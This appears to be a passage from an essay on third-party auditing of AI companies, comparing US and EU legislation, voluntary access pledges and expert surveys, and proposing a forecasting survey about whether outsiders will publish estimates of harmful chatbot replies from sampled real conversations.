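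The gap between how desirable audits are and how likely they are is easier to see in legislation. American lawmakers dropped compulsory audits that experts favoured, while the EU will require an audit of ChatGPT from 2027. The deepest access so far came from voluntary pledges, which seems at odds with the European panel's rejection of self-regulation. But OpenAI's pledge of "employee-like access" has already shrunk to a programme that one of its own assessors says falls short of that description. This resembles the British experience that the panel's respondent complained about, and on balance it supports the panel's distrust.

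For ordinary users, the most important omission from both the surveys and the access agreements is outside review of their conversations. In 2023, 98% of the experts agreed that companies should closely monitor how people use their deployed systems, but none of the survey's statements was about outsiders checking the results. Conversation logs came up only among the practices respondents added themselves, where one suggested that companies should save them. Uuk and colleagues asked about audits before deployment, when a new chatbot has no users yet. The embedded evaluators' published scopes don't include consumers' conversations either.

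A more useful survey would specify the audit and ask each stakeholder group all four questions about it. For the last one, researchers could ask companies, auditors, regulators and civil society groups for the probability that, by the end of 2028, an outside body will publish an estimate of how often a leading chatbot gives harmful replies, based on a random sample of its real conversations. They could then grade the forecasts with the Brier score, a common method that squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A 20% forecast would get a penalty of 0.64 if the estimate appeared and 0.04 if it didn't. One question would show little, but after a few dozen, legislators would know whether company staff or their critics were better at predicting what companies will accept.
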